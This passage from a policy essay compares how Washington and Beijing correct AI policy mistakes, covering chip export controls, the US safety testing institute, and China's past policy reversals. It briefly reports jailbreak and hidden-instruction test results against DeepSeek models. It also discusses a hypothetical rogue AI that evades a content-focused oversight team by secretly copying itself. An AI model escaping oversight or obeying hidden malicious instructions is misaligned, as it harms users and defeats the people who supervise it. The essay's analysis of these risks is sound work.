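Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed requiring companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which the White House opposed (Roll Call, 2026). By July lawmakers were trying to put three chip measures into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

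The last committee chairman whose approval the measures needed agreed on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, summarises them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way for officials to check that nobody has diverted them.
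- The Match Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies.

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, though it has passed one every year for half a century. If it does, the bill will settle less of the policy on chip sales to China than the politics suggest. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so under the bill as described, the president could resume H200 sales. Lau and colleagues described a November draft as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, but the version Eastland describes guarantees the ban for only 18 months.

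A statute would still be harder to reverse than a letter or a licence, so critics of volatile policy should welcome one. The scandal around Huang seems to have helped the measures more than any official review of the controls did. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren trying to move the discussion from Huang's private life to why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk.

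### The federal testing body

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI safety, and placed it inside NIST. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while its British counterpart had started with £100 million. In 2024 Congress considered bills to establish the institute in law but passed none of them, so a later commerce secretary could rename, reshape or close it.

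The US AI Safety Institute's main achievement was signing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn the American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, followed by OpenAI's o1. Testers gave each model tasks in areas such as biology, hacking and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. These comparisons show whether a new model makes a dangerous task noticeably easier. Testing before release can also give a company time to add safeguards.

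The institute lost people quickly in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February and later joined Anthropic. Christina Knight, a senior policy adviser, had moved to Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, by the time she wrote *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025). Press reports in February said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly recent hires. The plan especially threatened the institute because it was only fifteen months old.

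Its purpose changed too. In March Wired reported that NIST had told outside research partners to drop references to AI safety and fairness and to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to test for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, make voluntary agreements with companies, and assess foreign AI systems.

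CAISI published its assessment of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in their tasks. These are useful safety results, though an agency with orders to promote American AI has an obvious reason to publish results that favour American models. The interest in Chinese models didn't come only from Trump, since Knight, who had worked under Biden, also warned about DeepSeek's censorship and the risk of hidden code in Chinese models.

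CAISI also kept testing American models. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. But in June 2026 Trump put the National Security Agency, not CAISI, in charge of the classified hacking tests for his review of frontier models.

So the testing survived, and CAISI mainly lost experienced people, work on subjects outside security, and a settled role. After the suspension of Fable 5, Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, told Politico that the administration had dismissed the risks and so had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan isn't neutral, and CAISI clearly did some preparatory work. Still, the government did have to improvise in June 2026,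 and a larger testing staff might have given Anthropic a written assessment of Fable 5 instead of verbal evidence.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to volatility. A government that had never cared much about AI safety could also have kept a small institute with a narrow purpose, without reversing anything. And Congress had already given the institute very little money under Biden. Volatility better explains the departures and the time the remaining staff spent waiting to learn what their job was.

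### What companies wanted

Technology companies had supported Trump's light approach to AI, and many had disliked Biden's rules. By late June 2026, with Fable 5 still suspended, some missed those rules, because nobody outside the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process" instead of one-off licences. An adviser to several leading developers said they were "walking on eggshells". They wanted answers but feared that the government would respond with export controls if they pressed for them. This fear makes the policy harder to correct, because the government loses feedback from companies that stay quiet.

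Khan even called the result an almost complete moratorium on new releases. That claim was soon out of date, since Lutnick lifted the last controls on Fable 5 the day after PYMNTS published it. The complaints also came from a few people, some anonymous, at the worst moment of the dispute. They are good evidence that companies disliked unpredictable rules, but much weaker evidence that companies would have welcomed strict ones.

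Chip suppliers have a similar complaint, with more money at stake. A company that followed BIS's advice on renting could now face penalties for doing so. Some companies will trust official guidance less as a result, including the next administration's.

### Talks with other countries

Stewardship also depends on other governments, which have to judge whether an American promise will last. The Biden administration signed the joint statement at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Three months later, the new administration sent Vice President JD Vance to the Paris AI Action Summit. Knight reports that the administration barred key AI policy staff from attending, including the person who had planned a panel there and represented the US at earlier summits. The delegation held few meetings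 with individual countries and refused to sign the summit's joint statement.

Knight agreed with much of what Vance said in Paris, including his warning about heavy regulation, so her objection wasn't partisan. She thought that the US couldn't lead without allies and that leaving its experts at home would make those allies doubt the US. Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement, so the US refusal alone doesn't show that the US had become unreliable. Leaving the experts at home is stronger evidence, because relationships between officials take years to build and a new delegation can't inherit them.

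The AI talks between the United States and China followed a similar course. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until the Trump administration resumed them in May 2026. The two governments widened them that September.

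The two-year break in talks may have done little harm, because the Geneva meeting lasted a day and produced no joint statement. But both countries' models improved enormously in that time, and officials who had met regularly would have known whom to call when something went wrong, so the harm may also have been large. Nobody can measure the effect of meetings that didn't happen. The governments could start talking again, though they couldn't recover the lost time.

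### What stayed the same

Other parts of policy were steadier. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since October 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts", but with a clear long-term trend towards tighter limits. Three administrations have kept some controls on chip technology. Throughout the dispute over the H20 and H200, the US government never approved sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips out of the country. He also kept the federal testing agreements that began under Biden. The reversals mostly concerned chips a generation or more behind the best, sales to third countries, and who should test what.

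The chip controls also show that a stable policy can be a bad one. BIS left the unclear wording of its October 2023 rule unchanged for three years, while its officials advised that renting out computing power was allowed. Chinese companies used the gap the whole time, and it took a policy reversal to close it.

The earlier comparison between a steady country and one that alternates between policies is hard to apply to chips, because the two sides disagree about which policy is the bad one. Wright would say Washington followed it from 2022 to 2025, and Mast would say it began in December 2025. But some of the damage doesn't depend on who is right. BIS could have announced a replacement for the diffusion rule on the day it dropped the rule, and Lutnick could have given the testing body a new job without several months of uncertainty.

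## China's record of changing course

Premise 3 of the argument for an American lead is that autocracies, including China, correct their errors less often or later than democracies. This is harder to test for China than for the United States because the correction lag starts at the first public sign that a policy is failing, and a government that censors the press can delay that sign. A country that hid its errors well would seem to correct them quickly. For China, a fairer starting point is the first warning that officials received, whether or not the public heard it.

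### Slow corrections

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that moved farmers into huge communes and put many of them to work making steel. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain from the villages as if the reports were true. The famine that followed was the largest on record. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) puts the deaths at nearly 30 million and notes that the policies went uncorrected for three years.

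Sen blames the lack of opposition parties, free newspapers and contested elections. He argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing voters and critical journalists has to make one. India had its last famine in 1943, under British rule. His claim that democracies don't have famines covers only substantial famines in independent countries with a relatively free press.

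In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and its losses. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of officials who agreed with him, and the famine got much worse. Party leaders ordered an emergency retreat in November 1960, almost sixteen months after the letter. Censorship explains only part of the delay, because Mao had the warning in writing and nobody in the party could make him act on it.

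Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's rule. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) tests it against the Bihar famine of 1966–67 in democratic India. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) considers Zimbabwe as a possible exception, since the government harassed journalists but newspapers could still have reported a famine. Whether these cases break the rule depends on how one defines a substantial famine or a democracy, and neither had a death toll close to China's.

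A more important limit is that the rule covers only famines. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), China had raised life expectancy to nearly 70 even before its 1979 reforms, a much larger improvement than India's. India's voters and newspapers prevented sudden mass starvation but did less about ordinary poverty and disease, which also kill people but seldom make headlines. Some AI problems, such as the gradual loss of a government's testing staff, are more like ordinary poverty than a famine.

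China corrected the one-child policy even more slowly. The party introduced it in 1980 and enforced it with fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. By the early 1990s Chinese women were having too few children to replace the population. In 2004 a group of Chinese demographers urged the government to relax the policy, but the government didn't let all couples have two children until January 2016. Many local officials had an interest in the delay because they depended on the fines. The effects have outlasted the policy, and births have mostly kept falling even though couples may now have three children.

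Sen cites the Indian state of Kerala as evidence that coercion was unnecessary. By the late 1990s its fertility rate was 1.7 children per woman, against China's 1.9, and he credits literacy and public discussion for Kerala's low rate. India forcibly sterilised large numbers of people in 1976, but at the time Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended elections and was censoring the press. Voters removed her when she allowed an election in 1977.

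China suppressed early COVID reports for only a few weeks. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about a cluster of cases that looked like SARS. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. The government publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people, and it locked down Wuhan three days later. This three-week correction was faster than most of the American corrections on AI, but far too slow when cases were doubling within days. Openness alone wouldn't have guaranteed a good response, since American officials knew about the virus in January and still lacked a reliable test for much of February.

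### Fast corrections that went too far

China then kept infections very low for two years with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. This zero-COVID policy probably saved a great many lives before vaccines were available, but it couldn't cope with the highly infectious Omicron variant. In spring 2022 officials confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. In November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, a city under long restrictions, killed ten people, and protests spread to several other cities. The government dropped most of the rules on 7 December, about eight months after the Shanghai lockdown began.

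This change passes the test for self-correction. It is also good evidence for Mitchell_Porter's suggestion that the Chinese masses can force the party back on track. But it is uncertain how much the protests mattered, because officials had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and the virus was escaping control.

The government had prepared little for the exit from zero-COVID, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate about 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the next two months. Even the low end of their range, about 0.7 to 4.4 million, was far above the official count of about 80,000 hospital deaths. A planned exit that summer, after a vaccination drive, might have prevented many of the deaths.

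Angela Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire*, a book about how China regulates technology companies, thinks the pattern is typical. She told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Chinese regulation is marked by hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Regulators answer to the top leadership, so they do very little while the leaders' wishes are unclear. Once the leaders signal that they want action, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and does too much. Bad news about the results gets lost or distorted on its way up, so the leaders find out late and then change course abruptly.

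Zhang's main example is the campaign against internet companies. In late 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had presented itself as a technology company to avoid financial rules, and Zhang believes the regulators were genuinely worried about a bubble. On Christmas Eve the antitrust agency announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, Ma's other big company. Alibaba lost more than $100 billion in market value the next day. The agency eventually fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose on the announcement because investors had feared worse.

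The campaign lasted about 18 months, by Zhang's count, before the government signalled in early 2022 that it was easing off. Companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value by then, according to *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with Zhang in The Strategist. She says the campaign had few, if any, good results. Investors withdrew, and she thinks it widened the gap between Chinese and American technology companies. She also thinks regulators should have acted much earlier, because for over a decade they had let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies almost unchecked.

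Zhang's account weakens the earlier comparison between a steady China and an America whose policy alternates. If she is right, Chinese policy swings too, even without elections. But her model may make the system look more uniform than it is, because she developed it from a few dramatic campaigns, and Beijing's AI rules have so far changed less sharply.

### How Beijing has changed its AI policy

On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for public services that generate text or images, such as chatbots. The agency and six other regulators issued the final rules in July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls this an unusually quick turnaround. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) say that the agencies substantially revised the draft in response to public comments and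 became more tolerant of immature services.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) lists several provisions the regulators dropped, including a ban on building profiles of users and a duty to retrain a model within three months so that it would not produce the same illegal content again. The regulators also dropped a requirement to check users' real names, although companies may still have to do so under other rules.

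The consultation worked much like the comment stage for an American agency rule, and it fixed problems before the rules could do damage. Like Trump's cancellation of Biden's order, it still fails the strict test for self-correction, because nobody had yet seen the draft fail in practice. China at least let people comment on a draft, whereas the American framework of August 2026 was private.

Plans for a general AI law have gone back and forth. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, when it promised instead to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" (Geopolitechs, 2025). The legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued that this wasn't a retreat, because laws often go on and off China's legislative plans before they pass. She seems to have been at least partly right, since the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive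 AI legislation in May 2026 (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). A planning official repeated the promise on 3 November, but China still had no national AI law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

People outside the government can't tell whether these changes corrected an error, because officials didn't publish an account of what had gone wrong. China has no general AI law, but it does enforce narrower rules. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai regulators announced penalties for AI services that had gone back online without the required safety checks.

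Beijing partly reversed its block on Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. In January, after Washington had allowed the sales, Chinese customs agents were told that the chips were not permitted, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of training chips, and that Beijing still wanted to do without foreign technology.

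The change came about six months after the customs instruction and responded to a visible problem, so it was a correction, but a small one, because the government kept most of the original policy. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Chinese buyers were paying about three times as much for H200 servers as a year earlier.

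The New York Times has reported that the Chinese government is publicising court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. An earlier draft of the rules would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to hand the conversation to a person if a user talked about suicide.

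Much of the best-known evidence about the dangers of companion chatbots came from the United States, where newspapers reported on users who had become dependent on the chatbots and families sued the companies. Chinese officials could read those reports too. An autocracy can make up for some of its own censorship by learning from more open countries, but this works only for mistakes those countries have already made.

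### Would the party stop a dangerous AI sooner?

In June 2026 a LessWrong writer considered whether China might be the safer leader if the main danger is a rogue superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that escapes their control. The writer had shared the usual view that America must win the race, but changed their mind after hearing an interview with Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership.

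Shih told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's seven-person Standing Committee who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out "without knowing what the brakes are". Shih thinks the party fears that someone inside or outside China will use AI to take its power. He expects it to place teams in government agencies and companies that can stop a system if necessary. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has a team like this, because every major Chinese internet company does.

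From this the LessWrong writer argued in roughly four steps:

1. The party cares above all about staying in power.
2. A superintelligent system that nobody controls would threaten that power.
3. The party already has people inside companies who can shut things down.
4. So it may stop a dangerous system sooner than Washington, which might wait until a whistleblower went public and voters were angry.

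If this is right, the party's worst motive makes it safer. The writer also argued that Beijing was already willing to slow AI for other goals, since it had refused Nvidia's H200 chips and protected workers from being replaced by AI even though it was behind in the race. American companies, by contrast, had carried on after a 2023 open letter asked them to pause their most advanced training for six months.

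The chip policy is weak evidence that China would shut down its best model during a race. Beijing kept the chips out to protect its own chipmakers and reduce its dependence on the United States, and it relaxed the policy when AI training suffered. The worker rulings are slightly stronger evidence because they make AI less profitable for employers, but protecting jobs is still very different from shutting down the country's best model.

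The first objection, which the writer also raised, is that a government can stop a dangerous project only if somebody reports the danger. Officials in an autocracy may hide a problem or fix it superficially because they don't want to be blamed for delaying a national project. The writer's example was Chernobyl, and China's false reports of record harvests in 1958 are another. Whistleblowers would also have to tell the party privately, because China punishes people who publicise real problems. If the official they told wasn't interested, they would have nobody else to tell.

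Shih's answer to Patel suggests another weakness. When Patel asked what would make the party shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. A team looking for forbidden content might miss a system that avoided such content while secretly copying itself to other computers. The team could still be useful because it would have the authority to switch off a model. Shih was also predicting much of this arrangement, not describing one he had seen.

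Commenters disagreed about whether the party's desire for power would make it cautious. One suggested that the party might use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity, perhaps better than people could. In that case it would have a strong reason to keep a powerful system running as long as it seemed obedient. The writer admitted being vague about this. Another commenter replied that an American president with the same technology might also use it to stay in power.

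OscarD (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* He thinks fewer people in China have a deep understanding of the risk of AI takeover. He also argues that because America is ahead, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would race recklessly. He thinks a large American lead would leave time to slow down, but doubts America would use it. A commenter on the essay replied that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had met a Politburo member who took the danger seriously, and that this one meeting had left him with the impression that China was more likely to act than the United States.

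Beijing could probably act faster than Washington against an AI that openly challenged the party, since it would face fewer lawsuits and less lobbying. Its response to hidden or gradual dangers would depend on officials passing bad news up to leaders who may not want to hear it, which has been a weakness of China's system since at least 1959.

### Who pays for the mistake

The two countries differ less in how readily they reverse policies than premise 3 suggests. Beijing softened its generative AI rules in three months, while Washington took three years to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The two countries differ more in what happened to the people in charge.

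| Chinese policy | Approximate lag | What happened to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | 16 months after Peng's letter | Mao stayed in power, and his critic lost his job |
| One-child policy | More than 11 years | No announced dismissals of senior leaders |
| Suppression of COVID reports | 3 weeks | The party chiefs of Wuhan and its province lost their jobs |
| Zero-COVID | 8 months | The party chief who ran Shanghai during the lockdown became premier |
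| Campaign against internet companies | Over a year | No announced dismissals of senior leaders |

The party does dismiss people, but it chooses whom to blame, and the public can't hold the top leader responsible. Mao later purged Liu Shaoqi, who had helped to lead the recovery from the famine, and Deng Xiaoping could abandon Mao's economic policies only after Mao died in 1976. China then developed a custom of replacing its leaders about once a decade, but Xi Jinping removed the presidency's term limit in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. Shih adds that some officials keep Xi's trust despite poor records, perhaps because they depend on him. Patel described the American advantage as the ability, at least in theory, to survive a leader who isn't up to the job.

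That advantage comes too late if the danger arrives within one presidential term. A more immediate advantage of an American lead is better warning. If American companies lead, the first serious failures will probably happen in a country where journalists can report them and victims can sue, and Chinese officials can learn from them too. Those failures are more likely to happen where reporting them is dangerous if Chinese companies lead. This argument for an American lead doesn't require Washington to reverse its policies more often than Beijing, but it does require American companies to disclose what goes wrong inside their laboratories.

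## Cross-country statistics on policy change and its costs

The American record on AI is short, and outsiders see only part of China's. Economists and political scientists have studied similar questions with data on many countries over many decades. They have found fairly consistently that when the leader changes, policy usually changes less in a democracy than in an autocracy, which is awkward for the argument.

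### How much a new leader changes

Rice University's *New Rice book* describes a study in which the political scientists Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes examined changes of leader around the world from 1918 to 2018. They checked whether alliances, trade, United Nations votes and economic sanctions shifted afterwards. Democracies had more consistent foreign policies than non-democracies, contrary to Tocqueville's low opinion of democratic foreign policy.

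Leeds, Mattes and Royce Carroll studied in a 2015 article whether a country's UN votes change when a new leader depends on different groups of supporters from the old one. Votes tended to change, but mainly outside democracies. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found a similar pattern and explained it by the number of people a leader has to please. An autocrat may need only a small group of backers, and his successor may rely on another small group with different interests. An elected leader needs far more people, so successive governments have more interests in common.

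This should reassure anyone who worries that the United States can't keep one strategy towards China for long. But it weakens the appeal of premise 1, because elections that barely change policy also do little to correct it. The evidence is also only loosely related to AI policy. A UN vote has almost no consequences for the government casting it, and a president can cancel an order on AI safety without asking any of the groups that keep foreign policy stable. China's leaders usually take over from members of the same party, so the instability Smith found among autocracies may not describe China well.

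Mattes (2023), in *Book Talk*, applied the finding to the US transitions from Obama to Trump to Biden. She recorded the interview in September 2023, so it doesn't cover Trump's second term.

### Leaders who died in office

Simply comparing growth under different leaders can't show how much leaders matter, because voters are more likely to remove a government in a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this by looking at leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The economy doesn't decide when a president has a heart attack. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 usable deaths. The test had three steps:

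1. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.
2. They compared the size of these changes with the ordinary ups and downs of growth in the same countries. The ratio, *J*, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.
3. They repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier. It showed nothing unusual, as it should if the method works.

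For all 57 deaths *J* was 1.312, so growth changed by more than chance would explain. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality is

θ = √((*J* − 1) × σ² / *T*),

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (6 percentage points) and *T* is five years. That gives about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is enormous.

Jones and Olken found an effect of about 2.1 points among the 29 autocrats (*J* = 1.621) and detected none among the 22 democrats (*J* = 1.000). Inflation also changed after autocrats died but not after democrats did.

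Growth was as likely to slow after a leader's death as to speed up. Autocracy seems to widen the range of results. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him. Jones and Olken remark that democratic institutions might have stopped Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones.

This is probably the best statistical support for preferring an American lead in AI. If some mistakes are permanent, it is worth giving up the chance of a leader like Deng to avoid one like Mao. However, the benefit comes from limits on what a leader can do in the first place, not from a country's ability to reverse policy afterwards, which was the original argument. Those limits are also weakest for orders, letters and voluntary agreements, which American presidents have largely used to make AI policy.

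One reason for caution about Jones and Olken's result is that a democratic leader who dies in office is usually succeeded by a deputy or party colleague, as Franklin Roosevelt was by Harry Truman. Jones and Olken acknowledge that their test will miss the effect of leaders who resemble their successors. It therefore provides little evidence about elections that bring in the other party, which is the case that matters for premise 1. In their data, 310 of 1,184 departures followed a lost election, and only 105 were deaths in office.

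The second is that 22 deaths are a very small sample. *Shrinking dictators*, a later working paper, re-estimates the effects with a different model. It finds that leaders matter at least as much in democracies as in autocracies, and sometimes that their effect in autocracies is very small. It also concludes that growth during a leader's time in office is mostly a poor guide to what the leader contributed, especially in autocracies, where growth is noisier. On that view, even the contrast between Mao and Deng is weaker evidence about the two men than it seems.

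When Jones and Olken divided the autocracies, they found strong effects in the nine cases without political parties and none in the fifteen with them. China has a ruling party, so their overall result for autocracies may not apply to it. But the groups are so small that one or two countries could change these findings.

### Coping with shocks

A democracy might be better at surviving a shock even if it is no better at choosing policies. Rodrik (1998), in *Where Did All The Growth Go?*, asked why growth collapsed in so many countries after the mid-1970s, when the world economy became much more turbulent. He compared countries by how divided they were, using measures such as inequality and ethnic fragmentation, and by how well their institutions could manage conflict. Growth fell most in divided societies with weak institutions.

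Rodrik's explanation is that a shock forces a country to decide who will bear the cost. If groups within the country can't agree, they put off the decision or fight over it, and the economic damage grows. Reaching agreement resembles the last of the five steps in a correction, in which supporters of the old policy accept the new one. A serious AI accident could start the same kind of dispute among technology companies, their investors, workers and victims.

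But Rodrik used democratic rights as only one of four signs of good conflict management, along with the quality of government institutions, the rule of law and social safety nets. A country can have some of these without competitive elections, and China's growth sped up after 1976 under a one-party government. The United States has strong courts, but it's also unequal and politically divided, and division is the other factor in Rodrik's explanation. His results therefore support a democracy whose losing groups trust the settlement, and they concern shocks from which a country could recover.

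### What volatility costs

Critics of policy volatility can cite Fatás and Mihov (2013), who used data on 93 countries to estimate its harm to growth in *Policy volatility, institutions, and economic growth*. For each country, they calculated how government consumption normally moves with output, then measured the changes that this relationship didn't explain. The more those unexplained changes varied, the more volatile they considered the country's policy.

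In data that followed countries over time, a rise of one standard deviation in policy volatility went with long-term growth about 0.74 percentage points a year lower. In comparisons between countries, the difference was more than one point. If a country would otherwise grow by 2% a year, losing 0.74 points leaves it about 17% poorer after 25 years than it would have been.

Fatás and Mihov's measure roughly separates self-correction from oscillation. Before measuring volatility, they remove spending that rises in a recession and falls in a boom, because it responds to a visible problem. Their estimate therefore can't be used against reversals in general. It suggests that spending changes unrelated to economic conditions are expensive, though some of those changes could answer other problems, such as a war or an epidemic.

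It is harder to establish whether policy volatility itself slows growth, because badly governed countries tend to have both erratic policy and slow growth. Fatás and Mihov used several statistical methods to deal with this. In the working paper version of *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*, they accept other economists' finding that the level of inflation or government spending predicts growth only because it is a proxy for the quality of institutions, but they argue that volatility does harm of its own. However, their measure is based on government spending, and nobody knows how to convert a cancelled reporting duty into the same units.

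Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, studied a different cost, the one companies bear while they wait to learn what the policy will be. They built an index from how often newspapers wrote about uncertainty over economic policy, and checked it by having people read 12,000 articles. The American index rises sharply around close presidential elections, wars and fights over the budget. Baker and colleagues found that when uncertainty rose, companies in sectors such as defence, healthcare and infrastructure construction invested less and hired fewer people.

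When rules may change, a company can sensibly hold off until they are clear, and economists call the benefit of doing so the value of waiting. The delay is a problem for a government that wants the company to act now. An AI developer that expects the next president to abolish safety reporting, for example, has less reason to hire a permanent team for it.

Baker and his colleagues also found that the index rose before investment, output and employment fell, both in the United States and in a panel of 12 major economies. That doesn't prove the uncertainty caused the falls, since newspapers may write about policy because trouble is already on the way. In *Higher policy uncertainty curbs business investment and employment growth*, a summary of the work for LSE, they caution that the company results offer limited guidance about the whole economy, partly because they cover only government purchases.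 Censored newspapers would also be a poor measure of uncertainty, so the index can't show whether Chinese or American companies face more of it.

Lower investment counts as a loss in all these studies, but for AI it may not always be one. Policy uncertainty might leave more time to correct mistakes if it slowed the building of frontier models, but it would leave less time if it slowed the hiring of safety staff.

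### Promises to other countries

An American lead would be safer if other governments could rely on American promises. In *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, Gaubatz (1996) compared how long military alliances lasted to examine the old suspicion that democracies can't be relied on because voters change their minds. Alliances between two democracies lasted longer than other alliances. But alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy had no such advantage, and an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would also pair a democracy with a non-democracy.

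*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* replies that an alliance may last a long time without anyone having to honour it. It tests instead whether allies joined in when a war came, and finds that democracies did so less often. It suggests that democracies' informal promises are weak because governments change and organised interest groups skew policy. Democracies therefore have the most to gain from writing their promises down.

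Countries that promise less will break fewer promises, and in treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, democracies allied to each other were more likely to promise only to consult and to limit when they would have to fight. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that the NATO members most exposed to Russia were also the most sceptical that NATO would defend them, even after President Biden pledged that it would.

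The United States has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and left it twice. Barack Obama joined in 2016 on his own authority, without a Senate vote. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, as with the union notices, but these took place in view of nearly every other government.

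Under the Paris Agreement, no country could give notice to leave during the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. An agreement to test frontier models could usefully include a similar delay. A new president could still withdraw, but testing would continue while everyone else adjusted. The delay would help most if the danger arose before the withdrawal took effect.

Reputation may recover more slowly than membership. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports a survey experiment on 2,000 adults in Britain. Those prompted to think about American polarisation had a worse opinion of the relationship between the two countries. They didn't expect the United States to abandon its existing security commitments, but were less willing to enter future partnerships with it and more doubtful about its global leadership.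 Myrick reports similar results from 150 British Members of Parliament in *Featured Graduate Student Research*. MPs are closer than the general public to the people who would negotiate an AI agreement.

Newer work makes a quick recovery look less likely. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) asked people in several countries to judge whether the United States would keep its nuclear promises, and varied the party in power, the president's partisanship, the degree of polarisation and whether government was divided. They found little evidence that foreigners cared which party was in power. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* reports that polarisation did reduce trust, under both Republicans and Democrats. If so, electing a president who respects agreements won't restore confidence by itself, since foreigners know there will be another election. The lapse in the US–China AI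 talks after 2024 must have added to these doubts.

These are survey opinions, and governments often cooperate with partners they distrust. Rivals may also react less than expected. Researchers prompted people in China to think about American polarisation, and examined how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They found no robust evidence that polarisation made rivals more assertive.

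Myrick's later work raises a more serious problem for the comparison with autocracies. In IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, she describes using surveys and case studies to trace how partisanship can erode the constraints on democratic leaders. In the statistical research on leaders, those constraints are the explanation for democracies' steadiness, so averages over a century could overstate how steady the United States is now.

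### How long executive orders last

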